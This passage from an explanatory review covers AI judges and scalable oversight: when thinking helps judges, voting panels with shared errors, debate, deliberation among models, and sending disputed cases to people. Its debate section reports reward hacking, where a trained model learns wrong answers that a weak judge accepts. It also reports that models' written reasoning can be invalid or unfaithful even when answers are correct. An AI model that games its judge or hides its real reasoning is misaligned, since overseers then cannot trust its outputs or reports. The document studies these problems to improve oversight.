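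Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility is more subjective, since a missing option may be hidden in a menu that the agent hasn't opened. That can't be the whole explanation, because two people working separately mostly agreed. It also doesn't explain why the errors tend to be optimistic. Perhaps a judge with more time finds more ways the step might have worked, much as reasoning models estimate a figure that a mathematics problem leaves out. Such a judge would blame an agent for failing at something impossible.

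### Choosing when a judge should think

Across these studies, thinking helps a judge most when the material contains something to check, such as a calculation, a program, the controls in an experiment or the state of a screen. It helps less when the verdict depends on a remembered fact, a written policy or someone's taste. There are exceptions in both directions. With more thinking, Fable 5 seems to have improved on a matter of taste, and the small Qwen3 judges improved on difficult chat, but two judges got worse at assessing feasibility, even though people largely agree about it.

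A developer could turn thinking on only for the comparisons that need it. Suppose a judge makes 100 comparisons and gets 70 right in either mode, 12 right only with thinking, 6 right only without it, and 12 wrong in both modes. It gets 82 right if it always thinks and 76 if it never does. If it thought only on the 12 comparisons where thinking corrects its verdict, it would get 88 right. Zhang and colleagues found that this possible gain is smaller for larger models, whose verdicts without thinking are already better.

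They trained a program called a router to make the choice. It learns from comparisons with known answers, and picks the mode for each new one so as to get as many right as possible within a fixed average cost. A router that learns from one mix of questions may do badly on another, or overspend. To guard against this, the training gives extra weight to the comparisons that go badly:

*weight*ᵢ ∝ exp((*r̄* − *r*ᵢ) / τ),

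where *r*ᵢ is 1 if the verdict on comparison *i* was right and 0 if it was wrong, *r̄* is the average of these scores, and τ sets how strongly the weights differ. With τ = 1, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one. A similar formula gives extra weight to expensive comparisons when the training checks the budget. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the method gave better accuracy for its cost than other routers did when the mix of questions changed.

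A router of this kind can learn when thinking helps only if its training data shows which verdicts were right. For mathematics and code, a program can supply that information. A router trained on the safety proposals would learn when thinking brings a judge closer to the preferences of a handful of researchers, and about 40% of its training data would reflect one person's preferences.

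## Oversight plans that rely on longer deliberation

Developers most need AI judges for work that no program can mark and that people can't easily check. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. One hope is that a judge will do it well if it has enough time to think. The argument has four premises:

1. More time improves the overseer's judgment.
2. The improvement extends to contested cases.
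3. The overseer can tell when to stop.
4. Its written reasoning shows people how far to trust the verdict.

Longer deliberation is supposed to produce better verdicts and a longer written record for people to inspect, but it doesn't always do both. A judge that thinks for longer may reach the same verdict but write out a calculation that a person can check. It may also reach a better verdict through reasoning that nobody can follow.

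### Better verdicts, including on contested cases

More effort helped every judge whose effort was adjustable find planted flaws in experiment designs. The main objection to the first premise is that gains on one kind of task are weak evidence of gains on another. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual. Raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added an average of 11.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, which scores answers to medical questions against criteria written by physicians. Even that gain was measured using the best answer each model submitted during a run. Without feedback, models tended to reach a correct answer on HealthBench and then replace it with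 a worse one.

GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, did the HealthBench grading and may have missed real improvements, but that possibility doesn't establish a gain. A developer can rely on the premise only for the kinds of cases where it has measured a gain.

A deeper objection to the second premise is that a contested case may have no correct answer for longer deliberation to find. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work out when a person can safely accept a model's claim by checking parts of it, but they exclude statements with no definite truth value. Longer thinking also doesn't reliably make models recognize that people disagree.

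The best reply is that most contested cases have checkable parts. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has AI advisers work together to reduce a dispute to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. For a borderline post, a judge could check whether a phrase is a known slur and whether the writer was quoting someone else. If moderators agree on both facts but disagree about whether quoting excuses the slur, more time won't settle their disagreement. The premise is therefore plausible for the factual parts of a dispute and unsupported for the rest.

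### Knowing when to stop

Models are poor at allocating effort. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a point value for each question and one token budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used fewer tokens on later ones. Point values made almost no difference. The five smaller open models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the short exams and 40% in the long ones. When told to plan, models spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it to the questions worth more points. An AI overseer that behaved this way with a queue of cases would examine the first few closely and neglect the rest, however serious they were.

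A developer can avoid this by giving each case its own budget and deciding the stopping rule in advance. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc analyse a rule of this kind, in which a reviewer accepts a claim after enough successful checks and rejects it at the first failure. In the simplest case, with *n* independent checks,

*false claims accepted* = *c*ⁿ and *true claims accepted* = *r*ⁿ,

where *c* is the chance that a false claim passes one check and *r* is the chance that a true claim does. A true claim can fail because the model explains it badly or the reviewer makes a mistake. If *c* is 50% and *r* is 95%, the results are:

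| Checks | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 86% |
| 5 | 3% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% |

The best length for a review therefore depends on which mistake is worse, and choosing it requires a value for *c*. For some tasks, the value follows from the structure of the problem. If a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks at least one, checking a random requirement will find a fault at least one time in 20. But nobody can give such a figure for judging whether a post is hateful.

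Stopping early can also save compute. HealthBench scores had almost stopped rising by 16,000 tokens, and Caldarella and colleagues' stopping rule cost little accuracy.

### What the written record is worth

Written reasoning can help people only if they can read it and it contains the steps that matter. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores these separately as legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether it contains all the reasoning the person would need to reach the same answer. An AI rater gave five reasoning models between 97% and almost 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage. The scores are only for correct answers to hard questions, and they don't measure faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the process that produced the answer.

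Shortening a model's reasoning can remove useful steps. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly. The model's combined score for legibility and coverage on graduate-level science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. Training also affects how much useful reasoning each token carries, so a fuller record doesn't require returning to the original length.

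The objection to the fourth premise is that a readable record can be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on artificial school mathematics problems, where a program could check every written step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Models trained on reasoning from unrelated problems never wrote a valid derivation, yet they solved 82% of problems of a familiar kind. These models learned from artificial data, so the percentages may not apply to commercial models, but the results show that text can help a model reach an answer without being a sound argument for it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that seemingly coherent text may skip a step that only a stronger model could fill in.

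People also have trouble using long records of reasoning. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looking for mistakes in models' reasoning described the text as too long, repetitive and badly organised. They found it hard to connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched off. Models do both more often when they think for longer.

The reasoning format people like best isn't necessarily the one that best helps them find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people short pieces of reasoning in six formats, some with a planted error. With plain step-by-step text, people located the error 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct examples. With the most popular format, which states a plan and then carries it out, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Each person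 saw each format only once, so each percentage rests on a few dozen judgments at most. The examples averaged about four steps, so the study can't show how well people find errors in reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) warns that explanations often make an answer seem more reliable even when it is wrong.

Defenders of these plans can reply that nobody has to read the whole record. One participant in *When the Chain Breaks* asked for a tool that reviews each step and flags possible errors, so that people could concentrate on a few passages. Such a tool would make a long record more useful, provided it flags the right passages. This is a reason to keep the record for investigations, which is a weaker use than treating it as a measure of trust.

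### More judges instead of more thinking

The compute for longer thinking could instead pay for several judges and a majority vote. Suppose five judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently. The majority is right when at least three of them are, so its accuracy is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 68%.

If each judge is right only 45% of the time, the same calculation gives 41%, because voting raises accuracy when judges do better than chance and lowers it when they do worse.

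Voting removes judges' random errors but not the errors they share. Suppose 20 of 100 cases contain a detail that misleads every judge, and each judge gets 75% of the other 80 right. Each judge is then right 60% of the time, but a majority vote can't get more than 80 cases right, however many judges vote. If their errors were fully independent, a majority vote of 101 judges with the same 60% accuracy would get about 98% of cases right.

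In practice, AI judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. He estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with

*effective votes* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With *φ* at 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18. The panel got 72.0% right, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, and 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. The right answer in this study is the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were worth 3.51 independent judges, and that using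 different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors.

Majority voting also can't supply a calculation that none of the answers contains. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which tested a model on long step-by-step tasks, a majority vote among answers written without reasoning did much worse than reasoning with the same number of tokens. The evidence is mixed for problems that one attempt can cover. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* suggests that successive attempts explore fewer ideas than parallel ones because each builds on the last. But Sharma and Chopra found that successive attempts scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher on science questions at every budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

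### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that a judge who couldn't have found a flaw will recognise it when an opponent points it out. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people, roughly 100 in each of five conditions. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as mirror life, and then chose again after the models' arguments. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

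Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one of the answers and took questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may come from people changing their guesses. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could easily be due to chance with groups of this size.

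Debate had less consistent effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. It also lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only the solver's defence in three of five model pairings, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one pairing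 where the critic made no difference, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of debate, and further rounds added nothing measurable. On the programming problems, having a second solver defend its own answer didn't match that benefit, so the improvement there came from independent criticism and not just from extra compute.

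Debate can also make a judge harder to fool when a model trains on its verdicts. Such a model may learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less accurate during training and the model's own accuracy fell from its peak. With a critic, both stayed high for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

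This success depended on keeping the critic brief. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a complicated objection.

All the tasks in these studies had right answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the problem that a debater can mislead a judge by how it frames true evidence. This matters more when a task has no right answer. An opponent can offer a different framing, but the judge then has to choose between the framings with nothing to check them against.

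### Models that talk to each other

Models can also discuss a case as equals, with no judge. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) formed groups from three small models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models first answered alone, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds to reach a consensus.

In one study, groups of AI models estimated the number of disks in a jar from photographs. Discussion reduced the average squared error, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.195 for the mean of the three first answers to 0.164 for the consensus. It also brought groups closer to human reviewers' verdicts on 100 machine learning papers. In forecasts of 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup, the pooled consensus was more accurate than the pooled independent forecasts on 31. Its overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable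 from that of Polymarket prices, although the models knew only the names of the teams. However, favourites won 35 of the 44, so there were few upsets to help distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion in the two studies that tried them. In all three studies, the best single model beat the mixed group. That model was Google's in the jar and football studies but Anthropic's in the study of papers, so a developer would have had to test the models to know which to use. Discussion also takes more compute than averaging, and the comparisons didn't adjust for this.

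Carro and colleagues similarly found that diversity mattered when judges discussed a debate afterwards. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% for panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. Accuracy started near 50% because the researchers had told about half the judges to hold a false belief about the topic.

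Among the human judges, discussion did not improve on the debate result (63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after). Counting votes after the debate without discussion gave 62.5%, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence.

### Passing disputed cases to people

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes accepting an AI judge's confident verdicts and passing the uncertain ones on. It also warns that some confident verdicts will still be wrong, which is a reason not to let any automated judge make the final ruling on consequential decisions.

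Kohli's results show the trade-off. If a developer accepted only his panel's unanimous verdicts, 319 of the 1,000 cases would qualify, of which 290 match the majority human view and 29 don't. People would have to decide the other 681. The trade-off is similar when human judges who read a debate are filtered by confidence. Keeping only judgments with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but left just 27.6% of the judgments. At that rate, a developer would accept 276 of 1,000 judgments, about 69 of them wrong, and send the other 724 elsewhere.

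Passing a contested case to a person lets someone with the authority to choose between defensible answers do so openly, though their verdict doesn't establish which answer is correct either.

### Testing a plan before relying on it

Measuring the judge at several effort levels tests the first premise. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of compute and comparing models at equal budgets, since newer models often gain more from large budgets. An overseer should also separate the results by kind of verdict, because a judge can improve on one kind while getting worse on another. The extra computation is modest. If a judge averages 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 30,000 tokens per case at four levels, running all four uses 35% more tokens than running the highest alone. Paying experts to label the cases is usually the larger expense, but the same labels can be used at every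 level.

Rerunning cases with irrelevant changes doesn't require expert labels, but it does require rerunning each case unchanged to measure how often the verdict varies by chance. With the original, two altered versions and one unchanged repeat, each case takes four runs and so four times the compute. Someone also has to confirm that the changes are irrelevant and write some relevant ones, as the discernment score for moral questions requires.

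Reporting disagreement means publishing both the verdict and how the runs or judges split. The report should count each case as one piece of evidence, because ten judges on 100 cases don't provide 1,000 independent observations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, counting every vote separately gave a statistically significant result in 79% of samples of 100 comparisons, while counting each comparison once did so in 52%. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and split verdicts take up reviewers' time. The organisation also has to decide in advance what to do when the judges split seven to three.
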